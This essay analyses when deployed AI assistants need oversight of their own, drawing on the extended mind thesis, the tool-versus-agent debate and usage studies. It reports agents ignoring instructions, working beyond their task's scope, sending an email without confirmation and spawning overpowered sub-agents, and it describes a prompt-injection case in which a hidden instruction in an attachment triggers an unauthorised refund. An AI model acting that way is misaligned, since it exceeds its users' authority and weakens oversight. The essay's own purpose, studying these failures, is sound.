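# When an AI System Stops Being a Tool and Becomes an Agent for Oversight Purposes

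## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Oversight of an AI system is how people monitor, correct and stop it. With most software, the user does this. Someone who writes a letter in a word processor is responsible for the letter, and nobody supervises the word processor. Many AI systems in use in 2026 do not fit this arrangement as well, because they carry out tasks as well as help with them. The question is when such a system needs supervising in its own right. Two ideas from the philosophy of mind seem like they might help answer it. Coupling concerns how tightly a person and a thing work together. Parity concerns whether the thing does a job that would count as thinking if a brain did it.

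### An assistant that drafts, sends and negotiates

Suppose a buyer at a small furniture company gets an AI assistant for her email. In the first month it drafts replies to suppliers, which she reads, edits and sends herself. In the second month she lets it send routine replies from her account, such as confirming deliveries and chasing invoices, and looks through the sent folder on Fridays. In the third month she gives it a target price and a latest delivery date and lets it negotiate. It writes to three suppliers, accepts later delivery in exchange for a lower price, and reports back when it has a deal.

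The question is when checking the buyer stops being enough. In the first month it is enough, because she reads every message before it is sent. In the second month messages go out without her reading them, but this changes less than it seems to. An out-of-office reply also goes out unread, and nobody needs to supervise it, because she wrote the text and knows when it will be sent. By the third month she cannot know what will be sent, because what the assistant writes on Wednesday depends on what a supplier wrote on Tuesday.

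*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction in technical terms. Traditional workflow software calls a fixed sequence of other programs, while an agent chooses its next call based on what it has observed so far, so nobody can specify its path at design time. The difficulty therefore comes more from the system's choice of actions than from its ability to carry them out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an assistant as augmenting a decision that a human then executes, and an agent as replacing the human within a certain scope, which the human still designs while also handling exceptions.

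The third month already has a real counterpart. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic presented *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office in which its Claude models represented both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each in gift cards, and Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents then closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human input at any step. The deals averaged about $22 and were between colleagues, so they are little guide to larger sums or hostile counterparties, but they do show that people can brief an agent once and leave the bargaining to it.

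### Two kinds of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Different parties can operate these mechanisms. *Oversight through the user* means holding the user responsible and giving them the means to check and stop the system. *Separate oversight* means identifying, limiting, logging and monitoring the system itself, whatever its user does. An organisation can, and often should, have both.

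Relying on users for oversight is the older approach. Commentators have long called generative AI a tool and attributed its harms to how people use it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents have made this view outdated. The approach also requires little of developers beyond a notice telling people to check the output. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that when an agent stops to ask for permission, the user must also act as overseer, doubting each step of a job she wants done. In practice, users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention, which the literature calls approval fatigue. The intermediate steps also arrive faster than anyone can review them, and reading the final output does not reliably catch the errors.

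The evidence establishes that a click on "approve" is weak proof that anybody has checked anything, but it only partly shows that separate oversight is necessary. The paper argues for a position and gathers other people's studies, some of them developers' reports about themselves. The mechanism has a long history, though, and the paper cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The proposed remedy is mostly to repair the human's part, by adding deliberate points of friction to the software and by training and rotating the people who watch.

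*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that speed and scale make the problem worse. So does the difficulty of undoing an agent's actions. Rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state, and the furniture buyer may not have one once a supplier has accepted an offer. The same paper acknowledges that heavy oversight can defeat the purpose of deploying an agent, which is to have it work without supervision.

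The choice determines who gets checked and affects who is liable. An auditor who relies on the user will ask whether the buyer read the messages and knew how to stop the assistant, while an auditor who oversees the assistant separately will examine its logs. If the assistant is simply the buyer's instrument, a bad contract looks like her responsibility or her employer's. If it needs supervising in its own right, people will also ask what the developer that built it and the organisation that deployed it should have done.

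An assistant's permissions also depend on whose identity it uses. An assistant that works through the buyer's login can do whatever she can do, but one with its own identity can have narrower powers, such as a limit on the sums it may commit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case that shows why permissions matter. A state revenue department handles citizens' complaints with three agents under a revenue officer: one reads the complaint, one checks the records and drafts a response, and one updates the file and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A citizen's scanned attachment contains an instruction, invisible to human readers but legible to the model, to refund exactly 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The second mistakes the summary for part of the file and asks the third to pay. No component malfunctions, but an outsider's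 instruction gains the apparent authority of each agent it passes through. An inspector who examined only the officer's conduct could easily find nothing wrong.

### Tool, extension, agent

We need to define three terms before we can apply the philosophy. A *tool* is a system that a person uses but that is not part of that person's thinking and does not pursue goals over several steps. An *extension* is a system that is literally part of its user's cognitive system. An *agent* is a system, conscious or not, that pursues a goal over several steps and changes its actions when circumstances change.

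*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the policy literature, reports that "agent" had no clear legal definition as of the end of 2025. It quotes the working definition in Singapore's framework, which covers systems that plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives "using AI agents" but does not explain what an agent is. The review also found that writers use "agent" in two senses, for something that pursues goals autonomously and for something that acts on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation it serves. The definition above uses the first sense, so whom an agent serves is a separate question.

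The term "user" is also ambiguous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. If oversight depends on holding the user responsible, someone must first trace the chain of requests back to a person.

### Otto, Inga and the extended mind

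The idea of an extension comes from the extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for it in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with a story about two people going to a museum.

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She clearly believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down new information and looking up old information. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

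The natural reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, but they think this adds a step that explains nothing. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so the step would appear in almost every explanation of what he does, just as "she believed her memory held the answer" would appear in almost every explanation of what Inga does. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook wrongly gives that address. If the two men differ in what they believe, the difference lies in their notebooks.

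On this view, the information has to be available when the person needs it, but not at every moment. Otto can lose his notebook and cannot read it in the dark, but Inga sleeps and might drink too much, and nobody says her beliefs vanish when she does. Not every notebook qualifies, and Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's case, the coupling conditions: he uses the notebook constantly, can access it easily, endorses its contents automatically, and has endorsed them in the past. They have doubts about the last condition. The whole argument rests on the parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as cognitive in the head also counts as cognitive outside it.

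Many philosophers reject this thesis. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019), by Mark Sprevak, lists the main objections, including that the thesis expands the mind absurdly, that it mistakes being causally connected to the mind for being part of it, and that a more modest view is better, on which minds depend heavily on outside resources without including them. Defenders of the thesis have meanwhile applied it to AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes Clark's argument that AI systems can in principle function as extended parts of cognition, provided people practise "extended cognitive hygiene", his term for critically monitoring what they let in.

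Whether an AI system is an extension of its user's mind matters for oversight partly because the user would then have a claim against interference with it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that people experience restrictions on a generative AI system they reason with as restrictions on their reasoning, and that whoever disrupts the system owes them a proportionate justification, even if it only supports the mind and is not part of it. A complete log of such a system would also be uncomfortably close to a record of the user's thinking.

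### Two questions, four combinations

Whether a system is part of its user and whether it is an agent are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible. A system therefore doesn't necessarily become less a part of its user as it becomes more capable.

| | Not an agent | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not part of the user** | A route planner that a driver opens now and then | A negotiating assistant that gets one briefing and then works alone |
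| **Part of the user** | Otto's notebook, if the thesis is right | A trusted secretary who holds some of an employer's beliefs and also acts for the employer |

An AI adviser could occupy the same cell as the notebook. *AI as IA* (2025) considers a man, Theodore, who leaves ethical reasoning to such an adviser, and the worry that his judgements are then no longer authentically his own. A defender could reply that the adviser has become an extension of his mind, so Theodore is still doing the reasoning. The adviser might extend his mind without acting in the world.

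The secretary's cell looks the strangest, but it comes from Clark and Chalmers, who see no reason in principle why other thinkers could not partly constitute a person's mental states. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. A waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. A secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might embody someone's beliefs in a similar way, given "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility". All of these people pursue goals and adapt to events. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a distinct agent can also be an extension of someone else, so an AI system shown to be an agent could still be part of its user.

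However, the passage is short and concerns only beliefs. An accountant may hold a client's beliefs about her tax position and still embezzle her money, and the embezzlement would not count as the client's own thought. The waiter's case is limited in the same way, since he holds only beliefs about meals. So a system might extend its user in one function and act as an agent in another, and the extension would give no reason to leave its conduct as an agent unsupervised.

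Otto automatically endorses whatever he finds in his notebook, which is one reason to count the notebook as part of his mind. But a buyer who automatically endorses whatever her assistant reports is not checking it. The trust that supports treating a system as an extension of its user is therefore also a reason not to rely on that user to oversee it.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, were debating the distinction between tools and agents well before email assistants existed. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this distinction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes, displays the best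 one and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and the other options that scored well, while an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose that step. Karnofsky thought that even a vastly capable AI would be far safer if it summarised the calculation instead of executing A.

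Replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the summary conceals much of the difficulty. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and no human can verify how the protein will fold, the user who approves the plan is taking it on faith. He also doubted that software normally works by giving advice, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval.

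Four years later the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued, partly on economic grounds, that tool AIs would become agents. If a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double its speed while the reviewer stays. The better the program gets, the more there is to gain by removing the reviewer. Customers also want the outcome itself, and would rather be at their destination than have excellent directions to it.

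The rest of the argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which data to examine, or how long to compute, will tend to learn better than one that cannot, and an agent can always behave like a tool when action would not help. Branwen added that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers, so human checking becomes a weaker safeguard even where it formally remains.

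Karnofsky had already answered a version of the economic point. He wrote that if people were going to launch unsafe agents in a race for power, the remedy was security measures to stop them. But Branwen's essay has proved the better forecast of what people would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that the laboratories are trying to make AI systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

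Karnofsky's separable last step survives all the same, as a setting. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, describes a range that runs from systems that only propose an action for a human to approve, through systems that hand control back when they meet the unexpected, to systems that run continuously under nothing but a human override. The furniture buyer moved her assistant along that range in three months, perhaps without any change to the underlying model. The label therefore has to attach to a system as somebody has deployed it, with its particular permissions and its particular user. For anyone who has to classify such a system, the work falls into this order:

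1. Describe the deployed system: what it can do, with whose access, and what its user sees before and after it acts.
2. Measure how closely it is coupled to its user, and decide whether coupling of that kind could make it part of the user at all.
3. Test parity, by asking whether its work would count as the user's own thinking if it went on in the user's head.
4. Test for agency, whatever the answers about coupling and parity were.
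5. Settle whom the system acts for and who answers for what it does.
6. Choose oversight through the user, separate oversight or both, and return to the choice when the system's permissions or its user's habits change.

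## Describing the deployed system before classifying it

Anyone classifying a system has to say which system they mean. A model's name is not enough, as the furniture buyer's three months with her assistant show.

### What exactly to classify

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model. It composes the prompts, runs other programs when the model's output calls for them, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the task is complete. It also keeps a record of earlier steps, because a language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Without a harness, the same model only produces text. So persistence and memory, which make a system look much more like an agent, depend largely on code that a deployer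 can change without changing the model.

The harness alone isn't enough to classify a system either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, from autonomy, the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user. A system that runs in the background all day but can only call a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that can use many programs but stops for feedback before each step has more agency and less autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from usage data: an agent's independence depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it.

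The thing to classify is therefore the model together with its instructions, memory, permissions, user and the software it can reach. If every user makes a different system, a firm with 500 employees on one assistant has 500 systems, too many to classify one by one. But leaving the user out would miss differences in how much independence people give a system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how much independence they gave them in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained and the sample was not representative, but the gap between the two figures is wide. A firm could reasonably group its staff by settings and habits instead of describing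 each person.

### The facts to record

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. Those headings suit a catalogue of products, but a shorter list is enough for a single deployment. Someone has to fill it in by checking how the product is actually set up. The list below describes the buyer's assistant in its third month, with a few details added.

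| Fact | The buyer's assistant | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a task | The buyer, after which each supplier's email sets it going again | Shows whether a person is present when it acts |
| Who approves which actions | She sets the price and date; nobody approves single messages | Shows whether she can serve as a check |
| How long it runs unattended | Days, until it has a deal | Limits how soon anyone could step in |
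| Whose account it uses | Hers | Fixes what it can reach, and puts her name on what it does |
| Where it runs | On the provider's servers, connected to her mailbox | Affects what it could damage and who can stop it |
| What it remembers | Her target price and all past correspondence | Bears on coupling, and on whether a goal lasts from one day to the next |
| Whether it can start other agents | No | Shows whether the description covers everything that acts |

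Tasks that no person starts can be ordinary. Anthropic rated routine checks on the health of computer systems and monitoring email for urgent messages among the most independent uses, and both scored low for risk. A system can therefore run unattended and still do little harm, which is a reason to record that it runs unattended without yet drawing a conclusion from it.

The description should record approval separately for each type of action, because "the user approves its actions" would hide differences in what users allow and how closely they check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code off-limits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of developers often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without looking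 closely at the request, and 36% often let one access the internet and connected tools in the same way.

Where a system runs affects who is legally responsible for it and what people allow it to do. Of the respondents whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant them in a controlled or isolated environment. Memory is relevant to two separate tests. An assistant that has stored a buyer's preferences for a year begins to resemble Otto's notebook, and one that remembers an unfinished negotiation can resume it the next day without her.

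One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what sub-agents are doing or what instructions they have. If the main system can start sub-agents, its entry describes only part of the deployed system.

### A scale of user roles

Several of these facts together describe what is left for the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five roles for the user. It illustrates all five with one agent and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model, software and environment stay the same throughout.

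1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan that the user can edit. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
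4. **Approver.** The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires the user's consent.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses the scale to rate agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. The scale is a good shorthand and shows that a deployer chooses how much to involve the user, but it has some problems as a basis for classifying real deployments.

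One difficulty is the vocabulary. The roles on this scale belong to the human, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets it beside another scale on which they belong to the AI. A "consultant" is therefore a human whom the AI consults on the first scale and an AI that a human consults on the second. The five roles also proved slow and difficult to interpret when Wu and colleagues tried them on pilot participants, so the researchers switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

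A bigger problem is that one deployment can occupy several levels at once. In her second month, the buyer was close to an operator for price negotiations, which she still wrote herself with the assistant's help, and close to an observer for delivery confirmations, which she skimmed on Fridays. An average of the two levels would describe neither task. Using the highest level is safer, and the paper's proposed "autonomy certificates" do state a maximum, but an overseer can't tell from a maximum which actions reach it.

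The levels also describe the user's role as designed, which may differ from what the user does in practice. The paper asks how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. It notes that a level 4 agent that could earn money after one click of approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

The paper also proposes a test for assigning a level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and evaluators add more and more human help until it succeeds. An agent that fails alone only because it is bad at the tasks would be assigned a lower level than its design implies, even though level was supposed to be separate from skill.

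### How people use agents now

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. So the same product usually returns to its user within a minute, but about once in a thousand turns it works alone for tens of minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Duration is a rough measure, since a faster model gets more done in the same time.

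Anthropic also had Claude assess 998,481 individual actions by agents running on its public API. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures probably overstate the amount of oversight, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

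They are also weak evidence about the furniture buyer, because software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and a coding job with hundreds of small edits counts hundreds of times. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a negotiating assistant routinely sends similar messages.

How much people want to delegate to AI depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much of various everyday tasks they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, compared with 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. In their written answers, many wanted the AI to do most of the work and leave the final decision to them. But only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request for review, approval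 or some other form of control. The other respondents may have taken control for granted, or may not have cared much about it.

People care more about being asked first when an agent acts in their name. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. On a five-point scale, students rated their trust in the agent for this task at 3.10 and their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65. Another task was to choose which file to submit for a grade, where the stakes were higher but the student could still check the answer. Students rated their trust for that task at 3.80 and their wish to be asked at 2.40.

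All 20 participants named the missing confirmation step as a risk, though most thought the email adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped first. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the agent did the job well but went further than the user would have authorised. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the study cannot show whether irreversibility or having an outside reader made the difference.

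This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the kind of work hardly matters, but their categories were all kinds of software work, such as testing and documentation. Any of those can include both harmless and irreversible steps, whereas emailing a professor is a particular type of action. This is another reason to record approvals by action rather than by job.

The widest survey of what goes wrong with AI agents is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026). They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user had not expected or wanted. They sorted 6,623 such incidents into 23 types. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Work outside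 the scope of the task made up 7.5%, and consequential steps taken without asking made up 4.2%. Starting unnecessary sub-agents, or giving sub-agents too much power, made up 0.6%.

People post about what annoys them, so these are not failure rates. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Overpowered sub-agents were among the failures rated serious and hard to notice, so their small share of the posts may partly reflect how few users notice them.

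### Whether experienced users check less

People fairly clearly become less careful about approving an AI system's actions as they use it more. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People can also become less careful within a single session. According to the website Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's trials blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

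Anthropic offers a more favourable reading, that experienced users supervise differently. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. On this account, beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Some evidence from elsewhere supports this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but according to Hyrax they reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. When Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a failure, those who had experienced it were more likely to suggest clearer instructions or more manual checking than those who had only imagined it.

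Still, interrupting an agent only helps with problems the user can see, and the serious ones are the hardest to see. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. That might be good judgement, or they might have got used to failures.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more independence compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Careful code review did not carry over to approving actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

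The cause of this trend is uncertain. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and Claude Code began with approvals switched on, so part of the trend is users changing a setting they never liked. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, but the causation could go either way there too. The pattern matters more than its cause when describing a system. How much a user checked in the first week is poor evidence of how much she checks in the sixth month, so the entry on approvals needs a date.

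### How a description goes wrong

Product names don't reliably show how autonomous a system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies OpenAI's Operator as a level 2 agent, although it uses "operator" for the user's role at level 1. The paper's example of level 1 is Microsoft Copilot, but 58.9% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study frequently used GitHub Copilot in "agent mode". An inventory that lists "Copilot" as an assistant could therefore be accurate for some employees but not others.

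Two people can use Claude Code on the same day, with one approving its commands and the other leaving much of that to a program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the earlier default, in which the product asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, though users could switch all the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans, according to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier that screens for dangerous commands does much of the checking that the user used to do. Enterprise customers still have to opt in.

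Another mistake is to describe the rules instead of what happens in practice. A company's policy may state that a person must approve every action, but if that person approves 97% of requests, an overseer needs to know whether she reads them. Conversely, an assistant with permission to send email looks like an agent on paper, even if its user only ever has it write drafts. The unused permission still belongs in the description, because anyone who can slip an instruction into an incoming message could exploit it, as in the revenue department's refund case.

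Salerno and colleagues also distinguish what a system may do from what its user meant it to do. One of their interviewees approved an action expecting one thing and got another. Mittal and colleagues cite a user who wanted advice from an agent, which started rewriting the content instead. So it helps to record, for each type of action, what the settings allow, what the user intended and what the logs show. The buyer's settings might allow the assistant to email anybody, when she meant it to email only her three suppliers. If it also wrote to a fourth, the logs could show this, but a list of permissions would not.

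The logs matter because users often don't recall an agent's failures without prompting. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. When participants were given written scenarios, each type was familiar to at least some of them from their own experience. However, only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, so many deployments may have few or no logs.

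Finally, a description goes out of date. Under the certificate scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a developer would have to renew an agent's certificate whenever its technical specifications or its environment changed, such as when it gained access to a database. That is sensible, but it would not cover a change in supervision, such as a buyer no longer reading her sent folder, because neither the software nor its environment has changed.

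## Measuring how closely the system is coupled to its user

Once someone has described a deployed system, the next step is to find out how closely it and its user work together. This can differ between two people using identical software. The difference matters a great deal under the extended mind thesis, because the same product could be part of one person's mind and an ordinary tool for her colleague.

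### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers arrived at the coupling conditions by asking what makes Otto's case so clear. In full, the four are:

1. Constant use: when the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Easy access: the information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves something from the notebook, he accepts it automatically.
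4. Past endorsement: he consciously endorsed the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

"The Extended Mind" treats constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement as crucial, but calls the status of past conscious endorsement "arguable", because people might acquire beliefs without it, through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Clark and Chalmers set no threshold for these features, but they think the word "belief" fits a case less well as it loses them. Someone who rarely acts without consulting her Filofax, a paper personal organiser, is close to Otto. If she often acts without it, or says "I don't know" when the answer is in it, its contents are less clearly among her beliefs. For most people, the internet as a whole probably lacks several of the features, though certain files on their own computers might qualify. Intermediate cases may have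 no definite answer, or the answer may depend on how strict the standards are in context.

The conditions also stop the thesis from counting everything that affects a person's thinking as part of her mind. According to *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, these criteria, which Clark later called "glue and trust", admit only couplings that are reliable and persist over time. Meeting the criteria would not satisfy critics who hold that no causal connection, however close, makes a thing part of a mind. But the thesis's best-known defenders ask for them, and an overseer can at least try to measure whether a system meets them.

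### From conditions to measurements

Clark and Chalmers offer no measurements, but each condition suggests one.

| Condition | What to measure | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Share of relevant occasions on which the user consults the system before acting | Logs omit the occasions when she did not consult it |
| Easy access | Share of attempts that give her what she needs without difficulty | Effort matters more than speed |
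| Automatic endorsement | Share of outputs she acts on without checking | She may have checked an output that she left unchanged |
| Past endorsement | Share of content that she endorsed earlier and that is there because she did | Someone has to record where the content came from |

To measure constant use, an overseer has to start from the user's decisions, not the assistant's logs. For the furniture buyer, the overseer could list every order she placed in a month and count how many she placed after asking the assistant.

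To examine access, Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is only slowly connected to the rest of her mind. They say Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for the memory with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist to retrieve it. So an assistant that takes thirty seconds to answer could meet the access condition, while one that answers instantly might not if the user has to reword the question four times.

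Automatic endorsement is the hardest to measure. Someone who sends a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Whether she opened the sources and how long she spent reading are better evidence. Her employer could test this more directly by planting known errors in the assistant's output and counting how many she corrects. The count would show how much protection her checking provides, though not whether she missed errors because she didn't look for them or because she didn't notice them.

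Past endorsement requires that the buyer once agreed with the information in the assistant's memory and that it is there because she agreed with it. A delivery time that she typed in after a phone call meets both conditions, but one that the assistant picked up from a supplier's newsletter fails the second, even if she read the same newsletter and believed it.

Each measurement should cover one job, since a system might extend its user in one job but not in another. The conditions are hard to apply to jobs where nobody consults the system the way Otto consults his notebook, such as when a supplier's email triggers an assistant.

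*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a version of this problem in Digital Andy, a language model that the three connected to a searchable database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks Digital Andy a question, a separate app searches the database and gives the model the relevant passages, whereas Otto himself decides to open his notebook. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

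They asked whether a model can extend into a database, not whether a person can extend into a model. Still, the buyer in her third month is in a similar position to Digital Andy, because the assistant negotiates on occasions she did not choose. How often she consults the assistant is a sensible measure of its use as a source of information, but not of its negotiating.

### Two users of one assistant

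Suppose the company's warehouse manager uses the same assistant as the buyer, and both of them use it to look up suppliers' terms, such as delivery times and minimum orders. The buyer has spent a year dictating notes to it after every call. The manager has stored very little in it, and he works in a building with a patchy signal. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Buyer | Warehouse manager |
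|---|---|---|
| Relevant occasions on which they consult it | 95% | 30% |
| Attempts that succeed without difficulty | 98% | 85% |
| Answers they act on without checking | 95% | 60% |
| Answers that come from content they endorsed earlier | 85% | 10% |

If an overseer required at least 80% on every measure, the assistant would count as an extension of the buyer for this job but only as a tool for the manager. That cut-off is arbitrary. At 90%, the assistant would count as only a tool for the buyer too, because her score for past endorsement would be too low. That matters only if one keeps past endorsement as a condition, which Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt. But the manager scores lower than the buyer on all four measures, so the assistant is more closely coupled to her under any cut-off or weighting, which makes this comparison much more secure than either classification.

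Averaging the four scores would be a mistake, because it would rate an encyclopedia that is always within reach but never opened as a quarter of the way to being part of someone's mind.

The example also shows that the company could not settle the question by inspecting the product. If people have some claim against interference with their extensions, the buyer might reasonably expect a warning before the IT department wipes the assistant's memory, while the manager would lose little more than a convenience.

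### Content that nobody has endorsed before

The buyer scores 85% on past endorsement because the assistant mostly gives her own notes back to her. But generative AI usually composes something new. If she asks the assistant for a reply to a supplier, she can't have endorsed that reply before the assistant wrote it. Newly generated content therefore fails the fourth condition, however much she trusts it.

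Some answers aren't in the user's notes but follow from them. Suppose a user has noted that a supplier needs six weeks, and she asks when to order for delivery on 14 April. The assistant answers 3 March. She never endorsed that date, but she did endorse the fact it follows from, and people do the same kind of arithmetic with facts they remember. The case for treating the assistant like her own memory gets weaker the further an answer goes beyond her notes. A recommendation to drop the supplier might draw on those notes, but also on whatever the model learned in training.

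Trusting a source is different from having endorsed what it contains. If Otto let a knowledgeable friend write in his notebook, he would have good reason to believe the entries without having endorsed any of them. A defender of the thesis could reply that the buyer has endorsed the assistant, even if she hasn't endorsed each sentence, but that only shows that she trusts it as a source.

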